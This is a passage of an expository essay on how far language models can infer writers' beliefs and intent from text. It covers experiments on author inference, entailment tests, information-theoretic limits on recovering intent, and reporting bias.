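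The reader can go wrong only when an O-type author happens to draw five propositions from the same set. That happens with probability 2 × 1/32 = 1/16, and O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the best possible accuracy is

1 − (1/3) × (1/16) = 47/48, or about 98 per cent

Andreas trained a linear probe to predict the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token. The probe was right 98 per cent of the time on articles the network had not seen. If each proposition is one token, that is the highest accuracy possible, and the internal state held nearly everything the text had revealed about its author.

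The same assumptions show how much the network gains. A reader who knows that the author is A-type has to spread the probability over only half as many propositions, which saves one bit on each. A reader who has to work out the author from the text gets most of that saving almost at once:

| A-propositions read so far | Probability of an A-type author | Bits lost on the next A-proposition, compared with knowing the author |
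|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 0.02 |

Over an A-type article these losses add up to about 1.6 bits, roughly the information needed to pick one author type out of three. A model that doesn't infer the author loses ten bits. On O-type articles that model loses nothing extra, while the ideal reader still loses about 1.6 bits because it considered the other possibilities. Averaged over all the articles, a model loses 6.7 bits per article if it ignores the author and 1.6 if it infers the author. Modelling the authors therefore lowers the loss by about five bits per article, which is why training pushes the network towards doing so.

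Andreas also had the network generate articles. Of these, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and 36 per cent only with an O-type author. The true proportions are almost exactly a third each. The small excess of O-type articles could be due to chance or to occasional errors, since a single B-proposition turns an A-type article into an O-type one.

He then steered the network by starting it from its average internal state on A-type articles. It produced A-type text 89 per cent of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. Nobody had trained it to take instructions in this form.

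In this small world, the probe supports Andreas's claim that language models infer something about a writer's state of mind, and the steering supports his claim that this inference drives what the models write. He also cites experiments with models trained on real reviews and stories, where both claims are much harder to establish.

To show why ordinary text should create the same pressure, he considers a model that has generated "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next word happens to be "sentient", a plausible continuation depends on what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient is likely to believe. Few people in the training data hold that view, and the model does not hold it either. The model was not committed to such an author before the word appeared, but the text now constrains what kind of author could be writing.

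The encyclopedia leaves out most of what makes intent difficult to recover. Its writers have beliefs but no purposes, such as selling a car or avoiding a quarrel. They come in only three types and never lie. Andreas states that real writers have particular goals and that their beliefs are too complicated to list. The experiment does show that a network can sort writers by a hidden, unlabelled property because knowing that property makes the next word easier to predict.

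### What writers leave unsaid

Text also reflects general aims that writers share even when their beliefs differ. People mostly try to tell their readers something new. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is far more likely to continue with "One is orange" than with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing to it.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". They proved that, if writers behave in a certain way, anyone who knew the exact probabilities of texts could work out from them which sentences entail which, without knowing what the words refer to.

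Their simplest version assumes writers who pick at random from all the sentences they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

If x entails y, everyone who believes x also believes y, so they are as likely to follow x with y as to repeat x. If x does not entail y, some people believe x but not y. They might repeat x but would never add y, so p(xy) is smaller than p(xx).

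People do not choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues moved on to what they call Gricean speakers. These writers weigh information against cost, like the speaker in the Rational Speech Act model, but they also take account of what they have already said. If a writer with beliefs w has already said x, the probability of saying y next is

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α × information that y adds after x − cost of y)

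Now write $ for ending the text. If x entails y, then adding y tells the reader nothing, and neither does stopping, so only the costs matter. The odds of saying y rather than stopping are exp(cost of $ − cost of y). A writer who has just said y and considers repeating it faces exactly the same odds. For these writers, therefore, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

In words, "I have a cat" is as redundant after "I have two cats" as it is after itself. (In a later correction, Merrill and colleagues noted that the equation can also hold for some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.)

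They presented the theorem as an answer to Bender and Koller. It shows that text contains semantic information because its writers had communicative goals, and that some of this information concerns relations between sentences. Someone who knew all these relations could not tell from them which animals are cats, but would know a good deal about what a person commits to by claiming to have two cats.

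Extracting the information is difficult. A researcher who only counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them to run the test on four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. For ten-word sentences, the estimate rises to 10¹⁷. A language model might do better by generalising from common sentences to rare ones. However, the test depends on p(yy), the probability that somebody says the same sentence twice in a row. Because people rarely do this, a model can misjudge the probability badly with almost no effect on its average loss. Merrill and colleagues therefore doubted that the models of the time would pass, although the test worked to some extent in an artificial language with three possible states of the world and seven utterances.

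Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They used standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailing or not. The scores separated the two groups well above chance, though far from perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. On the broad collections, the models assigned higher probabilities to entailed continuations than to others. The reversed test worked better in models that were better at predicting text. It also improved over the course of training in one model that they tracked.

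Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, encyclopedia articles and reviews for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entailed. If writers always avoided redundancy, at most a few sentences in 100,000 should be of this kind. The rate per 100,000 ranged from 240 on Wikipedia to 1,880 in a collection of news articles. Of the redundant sentences, 44 per cent were repetitions and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. For example, a reviewer may describe what was wrong with a plate of oysters and then write that the oysters were disappointing.

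One reviewer complained that a beer had arrived with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Merrill and colleagues suggest that readers may infer from such a sentence that the writer wants to express frustration, not report the facts of the order. If so, the redundancy that undermines the test is also a clue to the writer's purpose.

The researchers tried two changes to the theory to explain the reversal. Allowing for writers who repeat themselves in case the reader misses something did not explain it. Allowing for writers who explain first and conclude afterwards might, because a good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, but this doesn't yet explain why sentences built on "and" and "or" followed the original theory. A less interesting possibility is that a sentence and its consequence usually share words and a topic, which would make the pair likely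 in any case. The researchers' control, a comparison with sentence length, would not rule this out.

The failed assumption weakens the test more than it weakens the underlying idea. Merrill and colleagues had to assume how writers behave in order to derive their equation. Training a network doesn't require that assumption, and if people repeat themselves when they are annoyed, the network can learn that too.

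### How far better prediction might lead

Some AI researchers have drawn much larger conclusions from the same mechanism. In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could ever do more than match human performance. Sutskever thought it could, because predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He argued that a model could deduce from text the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead people to write what they do. Someone could then ask the model what a person of far greater wisdom and insight would do, and it could extrapolate an answer from the people it had read, even if no such person existed.

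The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, the writer only had to choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model that reads the product first must factor it to predict what follows, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, someone told to make up nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, but a predictor would need to know a great deal about that person to give the next word a probability of 20 per cent.

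Making a spelling mistake takes no skill, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make does. Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts such mistakes to an actress who can play a clumsy man without being clumsy herself. He concludes that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

He is right about that, but he also claims that the task is harder than being a human and that trained models are predictors, not imitators. Several readers objected in the replies to his essay. One pointed out that the tasks people face also leave room for better-than-human performance, since a cleverer person does better at most of them. Others distinguished the training task from what it produces. Even if a loss function would reward factoring large numbers, we can infer very little from that about whether a network will ever learn to do it.

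*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies the argument to a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question. To predict the professor's answer, a model would have to predict how he understands the question, what he knows and how he applies it. If it can predict a novel answer the first time it appears, it must be able to reason about physics at least as well as he can. This conditional claim is hard to fault, because a novel answer can't be copied, but it doesn't establish how often models can make such predictions. The essay adds that post-training makes current models more than pure predictors. For example, a model may predict that a dirty joke is likely to end in a swear word and still produce a different ending.

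A third account, which became popular among AI-safety researchers in 2022, describes a language model as a simulator. It separates the model from the characters in its text, much as we separate the laws of physics from the objects they govern. One network can continue the letters of a saint and of a swindler, or write a conversation between them, without taking on the aims of either. Predicting well does not limit the model to clever or well-meaning characters, because the training text is full of people who are neither.

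Calling a language model a simulator means that the text it produces one token at a time can develop as a conversation or an argument between people would, because the network has learnt how such texts unfold. It doesn't require the network to contain a small moving copy of the world from which it reads off the next word. Yudkowsky rejects both "simulator" and "imitator", and thinks that most of the difficulty lies in working out exactly who is speaking. The two accounts agree on what matters most for intent, since a simulator also has to infer from the prefix which character to continue. Andreas's network is a small example of a simulator, as it could write as any of its three types of author but had no settled opinion about anything as a whole.

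### A thin record of thought

Like Piantadosi and Hill, Yudkowsky and Sutskever treat text as the trace of a richer process. Yudkowsky calls it the shadow of a person's thoughts. One objection is that text, like a shadow, may not contain enough detail to reconstruct what produced it. Doctors can find a tumour by combining X-ray images from many angles, but they can't tell from those images which gene mutated, however much computing they use, because the resolution is too low.

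The reply is partly correct. The sum over writers shows that training rewards a model for inferring z only to the extent that z changes the probabilities of words. If a woman would write the same letter out of kindness as out of guilt, no text by her will reward a model for telling the two apart. But the reply does not show that thoughts in general cannot be recovered, since most of the motives people care about eventually affect what somebody writes. A model is also trained on text by many writers in comparable situations, which is a little like having the many angles of the scan.

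Sutskever was more cautious when he spoke to Patel again in November 2025. He still described the pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but he said the supply is finite and did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He also said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. If he is right, models fail to recover some things for reasons unrelated to how much the text contains.

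### Where the mechanism fails

One reason is that the reward can be too small. In the encyclopedia, telling the author types apart saves about five bits on an average article. Suppose one article in a million came from a fourth type, and recognising it saved ten bits. The average saving would be a hundred-thousandth of a bit per article, and a network of limited size would gain more from learning almost anything else first. The reward is also small for purposes that are rare or that show only in a word or two. The repeated sentences in the entailment test had the same problem.

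A low loss can also leave part of a network's internal state unconstrained. The last step of the network's computation converts this state into probabilities for the next token, and it may ignore part of the state. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can therefore make the best possible predictions while the ignored part varies freely. Training a model to predict its own next internal state doesn't prevent this by itself, because the model can bring that error to zero by making all its states identical. Its next-token predictions would then reflect only overall word frequencies. The paper recommends measuring the token-prediction and state-prediction errors together.

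Several accounts of the writer may fit the text equally well. An O-type article, for example, mixes A- and B-propositions at random. Andreas generated it from a single author who believes everything, but two authors who disagree, and who toss a coin to decide who writes each line, would produce the same articles with the same probabilities. So would a clerk who believes none of it and copies lines at random. These people have very different beliefs and purposes, but no number of articles could be evidence for one account over the others, and a network that predicts perfectly need not represent any of them in particular.

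Statisticians call a hidden variable identifiable if the observed data are enough to determine it. According to *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026), the classical proofs of identifiability rely on either limits on what each hidden type can produce or additional observations. Neither condition generally holds for a large pretrained model, which is flexible enough to produce almost anything. Many different divisions into hidden types then yield the same distribution of text, so the researcher has to choose a useful one.

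Other recent results are more encouraging but rest on stronger assumptions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that hidden states are recoverable if, roughly, each has its own observable cue and enough other observations vary with it to reveal the connection. The neighbour who remarks that it is going to rain gives no such cue to her hope about the washing unless the text later mentions the washing line. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes results in which the hidden variables of language models are identifiable only up to a linear subspace. A researcher might then know that a writer's mood and purpose both lie in a certain plane of the model's internal state without knowing which direction corresponds to which. For models with a particular layered structure, the paper itself proves the stronger result that each recovered concept matches one true variable.

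Many of the earlier proofs rely on extra information such as labels. Andreas proposes that a language model might likewise benefit from even a small number of documents annotated with their writers' beliefs and goals, just as a few dozen annotated examples greatly improved results in research on learning grammar from raw text. Some web text already comes with rough labels of this kind, such as a byline, a star rating or the name of a forum.

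Finally, the network may be unable to do the computation. Andreas notes that planning programs usually search through many branching possibilities for as long as they need, whereas a language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, but the steps take up context that could have held information about the writer. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that a model has to predict on the fly what somebody may have spent hours composing.

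A model can therefore get either factor in the sum over writers right while getting the other wrong. In a chess game played by post, for example, a player may analyse a position for a week before moving. A model can infer from the earlier moves that the player is strong and wants to win, but still be unable to predict the next move.

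## How much of the intent the words can carry

A note on a neighbour's door reads "Not today". The writer may be cancelling a visit or turning away a delivery, and no reader, however skilled, can tell which from those two words. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can measure how much uncertainty about the writer's intent remains after someone has read a text. It also sets a limit on how often any reader can infer that intent correctly from the words alone.

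### Measuring the doubt

The basic measure is entropy, written H. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a person would need, on average, to find something out if he chose the questions well:

H(M) = − the sum, over every m, of P(m) × log₂ P(m)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely intents has two. If one of the four intents is much more likely than the others, the entropy is lower, because asking about that one first usually identifies the intent with one yes-or-no question instead of two.

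H(M | U) is the average uncertainty about the intent that remains after a reader sees the words. The drop from H(M) to H(M | U) is the mutual information, I(M; U), which measures how much a reader learns about the intent from the words.

Suppose a builder is equally likely to want a slab, to want a beam, to warn of a falling slab, or to warn of a falling beam, and that he only ever shouts "Slab!" or "Beam!". Before he shouts, his intent is uncertain by two bits. "Slab!" rules out the two intents about beams, which leaves one bit. His assistant can resolve that bit by seeing whether a slab is swinging loose above them, but a stranger who finds only the word on a slip of paper can't tell whether it was a request or a warning.

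Cheng and Cotterell divide the doubt that words leave into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who had both the words and the whole context. I(M; C | U) is the information the context adds for someone who already has the words. In the building-site example, H(M | U, C) is zero and I(M; C | U) is one bit. Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M | U, C) is generally small in real life, because people mostly understand each other. If so, the context would remove nearly all the uncertainty that the words leave.

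### From doubt to a ceiling on accuracy

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this doubt into a limit on guessing. Imagine that a reader guesses the writer's intent and an informant then reveals the truth in two steps. The informant first says whether the guess was right. If the reader is wrong with probability e, this message carries H₂(e) bits on average, where H₂(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If the guess was wrong, the informant also has to say which of the other intents was the true one. With |M| possible intents, that takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. Together the two messages remove all the doubt, so there cannot have been more doubt than they contain:

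H(M | U) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(|M| − 1)

For the slip of paper, the left side is 1 and log₂ 3 is about 1.58. The smallest e that satisfies the inequality is about 0.19, so no reader can be right more than 81 per cent of the time. In fact the stranger can only toss a coin between the request and the warning, and he will be right half the time. The bound is valid but loose, because it allows for the most favourable way of spreading one bit of doubt over four intents:

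| What the words do | Doubt left, on average | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave two equally likely intents | 1 bit | 50% |
| Settle the intent half the time, and otherwise leave all four equally likely | 1 bit | 62.5% |
| Always make one intent 81% likely and the other three about 6% each | 1 bit | 81% |

The exact limit on accuracy is the probability of the most likely intent given the words, averaged over all utterances. Calculating it requires knowing those probabilities, whereas Fano's inequality gives an upper bound using only the entropy and the number of intents. The bound gets weaker as the number of intents grows. Suppose there are a thousand possible intents, but the words always leave two equally likely ones, which is one bit of uncertainty. The bound is then about 93 per cent, although the exact limit is 50 per cent.

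The same limit applies to anything computed from the words. When a language model reads "Slab!", its activations depend only on that word and on weights that were fixed beforehand, so they can't contain more information about this builder's intent than the word does. Cheng and Cotterell point out that this holds even for a perfect learner with infinite training data.

### Experiments with invented words, subtitles and colours

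Cheng and Cotterell first checked the bound on six invented languages, each with ten intents and ten contexts. Some words name an intent outright, while others depend entirely on context, so the same word may mean intent 3 in one context and intent 4 in the next, and on its own is equally compatible with all ten. The languages ranged from all context-dependent to all explicit, and small networks were trained to guess intents from words. The networks never beat the Fano ceiling, but since the inequality is a theorem, this is mainly a check that the researchers calculated it correctly. In the language where 40 per cent of utterances are explicit, an ideal reader would be right 46 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), while the ceiling is about 66 per cent.

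The second experiment used Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener will know whom they mean. After dinner, for example, one person can ask another the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" and be understood to mean "Do you have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 subtitle lines that each had exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped. The speaker had dropped it in 20.3 per cent of them. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant from a single line alone.

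A simple rule that reads off the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" gets 85 per cent of the lines right. Cheng and Cotterell extracted activations from six models, three trained only on text and three also trained on images, and trained small networks to predict the pronoun from them. None of these networks did much better than the simple rule. The upper limit on accuracy, calculated using Fano's inequality, was about 93 per cent.

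Cheng and Cotterell appear to have calculated that ceiling from the 13 possible forms alone (the 12 pronouns and a gap). The models read the whole line, and other words in it could reveal the pronoun, so their true ceiling may be higher. The more informative result is that six models found so little in the rest of the line to help identify the pronoun. Training on images hardly helped, which makes sense because training images don't show who is sitting at this particular table. But the models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Cheng and Cotterell think it plausible that the best models would come closer to the ceiling.

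The third experiment used a game from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017), which pairs of strangers had played online. Both players saw the same three patches of colour. One patch was marked on the speaker's screen, and the speaker typed a message to help the listener click on it. Speakers chose their words to suit the patches in view, giving the same colour different names depending on the other two patches and using "blue" for several different colours. Listeners picked the right patch 97 per cent of the time when the three colours were far apart, 90 per cent when one of the others resembled the target, and 83 per cent when all three were similar.

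Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener had clicked on the right patch. They gave the same six models the message without the patches and had small networks estimate the colour as a point in a three-dimensional space, where distance roughly matches how different two colours look. They scaled each side of the space to a length of 1 and counted a guess as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the target. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 70 per cent, and every model scored below it. The human listener had a far easier task, since "darkish red" may be enough to pick out one of three patches but still fit a large region of colour space.

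The ceiling for colours is less secure than the one for pronouns, because Fano's inequality requires a fixed number of possible intents and a continuous range of colours does not have one. Cheng and Cotterell therefore divide the space into cells around representative points at least twice the tolerance apart, and treat naming the right cell as the task. In their proof, they state that a guess within the tolerance always lands in the right cell, which is false for colours near a border. For example, a line from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.25 could have representative points at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the intended values are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.3, a reader who always guesses 0.25 is within the tolerance every time. But half the values belong to the cell around 0 and half to the cell around 0.5, so one bit of uncertainty about the cell remains after reading the words, and the formula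 would cap the reader's accuracy at 77 per cent.

An artificial version of the test would hardly have revealed this, because its intended values lay in tight clusters around the representative points. Cheng and Cotterell also had to use a trained classifier to estimate the uncertainty. If the classifier missed information in the messages, their estimate of the uncertainty was too high and the ceiling too low. The 70 per cent ceiling is therefore an estimate, not a proven limit, though a short colour description almost certainly covers many shades.

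### One line or a whole document

Cheng and Cotterell describe text-only models as systems that do not observe context, which was true in their experiments because each model read one line or one message. A model halfway through a letter, however, has the earlier text, which also belongs to C. Write T for the earlier text and S for the situation outside the text. What the context adds then divides again:

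I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; S | U, T)

Giving the model the earlier text removes the first amount and leaves the second. If the line before "Have chewing gum?" was "My breath smells of garlic", the missing pronoun is probably "you". Cheng and Cotterell did not test this but name it as a next step.

A reader can also infer something about the situation from the utterance itself. "The darker blue", for example, implies that a lighter blue was in view. Monroe and colleagues found that speakers used superlatives such as "the lightest one" in 16.7 per cent of messages when all three colours were alike, compared with 2.2 per cent when they were far apart. Such clues are useful, but they can't raise the limit on how much intent a reader can recover from the words, because H(M | U) already accounts for everything that can be inferred from them.

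Human readers face the same limit. A native speaker of Mandarin who sees a single subtitle in isolation has no more information about the dropped pronoun than a model given the same line. Both can draw on how people usually talk, but neither has the dinner conversation the line came from. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether people read better than machines. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that it fits with findings that base models do worse than people at understanding implicatures. But if people and models read the same test questions, the limit is the same for both, and any gap between them must have another cause.

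How much the limit matters depends on the kind of writing. The two tests on natural language used speech between people in the same room and messages between people looking at the same screen, who have good reason to leave things out. Someone writing an encyclopedia article or a safety manual expects strangers to read it and has to put more of the context into words. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that where models do well at inferring what a speaker meant, the words may contain a lot of information about the meaning. These experiments did not measure how much uncertainty, in bits, an ordinary page of prose leaves about its writer's purpose. We would learn much more about language models from that measurement than from a result about isolated subtitles.

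### Doubt that more training can remove

"More text" can mean a longer document to read or a larger body of text to learn from. A longer document can supply missing context. A larger training set does something else, which is easiest to see from a learner's average prediction loss when it assigns probabilities to intents:

average loss = H(M | U) + the average mismatch between the learner's probabilities and the true ones

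The first part is a property of the language and is the same for every learner. The second part is estimation error, which shrinks as a learner sees more examples and would be zero for a perfect learner.

Suppose that "Slab!" is a request 70 per cent of the time and a warning otherwise. A learner who sees 100 cases with the intent attached will typically misjudge that percentage by four or five points. After 10,000 cases, the typical error is under half a point. But even a learner who knows the exact percentage will misread three out of ten utterances from the word alone, with 0.88 bits of uncertainty remaining about each one.

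Cheng and Cotterell write that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn", and they conclude that their result also limits how far a model can learn meanings from text. This is right about the intent behind a single utterance without context, but it doesn't follow for the general rule that connects situations, words and intents. A learner might know that "Slab!" is a warning when a slab is swinging loose and a request otherwise. Given only the written word, he would still have to guess the intent, but he would guess correctly once someone described the site. He could even have learnt the rule from text, if enough of the text described such scenes.

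The theorem therefore supports Bender and Koller less than it first appears to. In the experiments, the small networks failed on cases where the words don't settle the intended meaning. They had received thousands of utterances with the intended meanings attached, so they didn't fail because they had to find out which intents go with which expressions.

Other theoretical work describes what next-word prediction would teach a model if estimation error disappeared. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both a passage and its next word. They prove that, under certain conditions, an ideally trained model's representation f(x) of a passage x is approximately

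f(x) ≈ A × (the list of log P(c | x), one for each combination of concepts c) + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. In other words, the activations hold a mixture of the probabilities that an ideal reader would give to the hidden concepts. This is encouraging, because someone with incomplete evidence should end up with probabilities. If the note on the door leaves an even choice, the right thing to represent is an even choice.

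However, the approximation holds only if the text almost completely determines the concepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since a speaker's intent, for example, can shape a sentence without being observable in it. A follow-up paper, *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), expresses the condition as an entropy and assumes that the uncertainty about the concepts, given the text, is close to zero. This is the same kind of quantity as Cheng and Cotterell's H(M | U), so the positive theorem applies where their ceiling is near 100 per cent. Even then, separating the mixture into individual concepts is a further problem, because many different separations fit the same activations. *Concept Component Analysis* handles this by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any one passage.

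### Learning from what writers assert

A different kind of limit concerns whether a learner could work out the rule itself. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines this through the unit tests that Bender and Koller had conceded might carry some meaning. When a programmer writes "x = 3" and then "assert x == 3", a reader can tell that "x" and "3" have the same value at that point. Ordinary sentences can provide similar evidence. Since people mostly try to say true things, a learner can treat "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" as evidence that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

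To find the limits of such evidence, Merrill and colleagues gave their imaginary learner much more of it than any text contains. The learner can ask an always-correct oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given textual context. It must use a finite number of questions to build a representation of each expression. It must then use these representations to tell whether two expressions are equal in a given context, without asking any more questions. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation, and it requires knowing which expressions share a value but not what that value is.

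Emulation is possible in any strongly transparent language, meaning one where an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the expression. For "2+6", the first positive answer comes at "8", and the learner stores the position of "8" in the list. For "4+4", it stores the same position. Two expressions have equal values exactly when their stored positions match. The search always ends, because in the worst case the learner reaches the expression itself.

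This method fails when the value of an expression depends on its surroundings. In the counterexample, each program states a number n and defines a function that reports whether n is less than a secret number M. M is the same in every program but is never written out, and it may be infinite. The learner has to determine when the function's result is the same as "True". If it tests n = 5, 80 and 1,000 and the answer is yes each time, M could be 1,001 or infinite. Both give the same answers and so lead to the same representations, but they give different results for n = 2,000. However many values the learner tests before it stops, some finite M fits all the answers but makes its representations wrong for larger n.

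The impossibility comes from combining a hidden value with an unlimited supply of contexts and a ban on mistakes. Context-dependence alone does not produce it, because a learner that knew M could handle every program even though the function's value would still vary with n. If n never exceeded a million, about 20 well-chosen questions would be enough to find M, because each answer can halve the remaining range. People who understand a language still make mistakes in it, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows no errors and that a probabilistic version might give different results.

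In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a model of GPT-2's design only on strings stating that one logical formula equals another, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)". They built the formulas from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". Without further training, the model evaluated new formulas as true or false with 97 per cent accuracy. Wu and colleagues present this as a reply to Bender and Koller's claim that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". But when they left out strings that equate a formula with itself, a probe could no longer identify equal formulas from the model's activations.

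They then changed the language so that a negated "true" or "false" in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of that word in a neighbouring part. The model's average accuracy fell to 91 per cent and became much less consistent. The accuracy of a second model, trained to fill in blanks, fell from 95 per cent to chance. The language was harder to learn when meaning depended on the surrounding text, but the first model still learnt much of it, perhaps because the formula contained all the necessary information.

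English differs from these languages in ways that mostly make the learner's task harder. In Merrill and colleagues' languages, an expression's value can depend on the surrounding text but not on the state of the world, whereas in English "the dog" can refer to a different animal in every household. In English sentences about what someone believes or wants, swapping two names for the same person can also change the meaning. Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Wu and colleagues tested the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT on sentences of this kind and found no sign that the models' representations distinguished verbs that allow such a change, such as "wants to meet", from verbs that don't. Both models are tiny by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

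A body of text also comes from many people who disagree. Merrill and colleagues consider an oracle that returns "yes" if at least one author would give two sentences the same truth value. Suppose two columnists both reject "The ring road eased traffic" and "The ring road was cheap". The oracle returns "yes". If the second columnist then accepts that the road was cheap, the oracle still returns "yes", because the first columnist rejects both sentences. No number of questions to the oracle would reveal that someone now believes the second sentence while no one believes the first.

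This is an obstacle for a learner that receives only pooled answers, but a reader of actual text can get some idea of who is speaking. Andreas's network learned to sort an encyclopedia's articles by author type without labels. Text also contains evidence other than assertions of equality. The later theorem about entailment, for example, relied on writers' reluctance to repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to natural language, but say they have proved nothing about it.

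They also consider a version of their model in which the values are communicative intents and an all-knowing oracle tells the learner whenever two utterances express the same one. The impossibility result still holds. Cheng and Cotterell see a common lesson, that text-only systems lack a connection to the world outside language. In the secret-number example, though, text alone would be enough if one writer had mentioned that the number is 1,001.

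## Recovering the context that writers leave out

People rarely write down what their readers already know. Someone introducing a friend doesn't mention that he has two legs, and someone who says they paid for a book doesn't add that they then owned it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the resulting mismatch between the world and its description in text "reporting bias". This bias affects what a text-only model can learn about everyday objects and events. It also affects what the model can learn about writers, because they leave out the parts of their situation that they take for granted.

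### Why the usual goes unmentioned

Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". In 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often.

Writers leave out context for two reasons. They try to be informative, as Grice held, so they omit what readers already know or can work out. They also write about what interests people, so a description may mention someone's brown hair, which is common, but omit a scratch on their arm, which is unusual. Some knowledge hardly ever appears in text because people acquire it before they can read or even speak, such as that solid objects keep their shape, that nobody can grab something out of reach, and that people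 do and say things for reasons. Readers need to know this last fact before they can start looking for an intent.

How often a text mentions something therefore depends on two quantities:

frequency in text ∝ frequency in the world × readiness to mention it

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found "green banana" 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. If nine out of ten bananas people see are yellow and the tenth is green, writers must be about 39 times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green. Someone who only counts phrases cannot separate how common each colour is from how often writers mention it, and might conclude that most bananas are green.

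Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 objects has each of 11 colours. In the scanned books, the names of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, came after a colour word 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. Picking the most frequent colour word gave the right colour for only 43.9 per cent of the single-coloured objects. The best language model of the time, with a few hundred million parameters, got 42.9 per cent.

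Much larger models overcame most of this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3 per cent on the same objects and Google's PaLM 80.8 per cent. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's judgments, while their match with the word counts levelled off or fell. The counts covered only colour words directly before the object, so the large models may have memorised longer passages that state the usual colour outright. That would still be recovery from text, though less impressive. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) likewise notes that text-trained models learn a good deal about the perceptible world despite the bias.

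Writers also reveal assumptions they don't state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is worth saying only if dropped glasses usually break. Omissions can also be evidence. Writers rarely mention that a Canadian citizen was born in Canada, but may well write "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Suppose nine out of ten citizens were born in the country, and writers mention the birthplace of half the foreign-born citizens and one in 20 of the native-born. If an article doesn't mention its subject's birthplace, the probability that the subject was born in the country rises from 90 to 94 per cent.

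Short standalone texts offer fewer such clues. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined a collection of two billion web images with captions. People are likelier to caption a photo "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". The researchers estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the captions describe where one thing is relative to another, and only 0.2 per cent describe what comes before or after. Systems trained to match these images with captions did not get better at spatial or temporal questions with more data or parameters, though they improved somewhat at counting.

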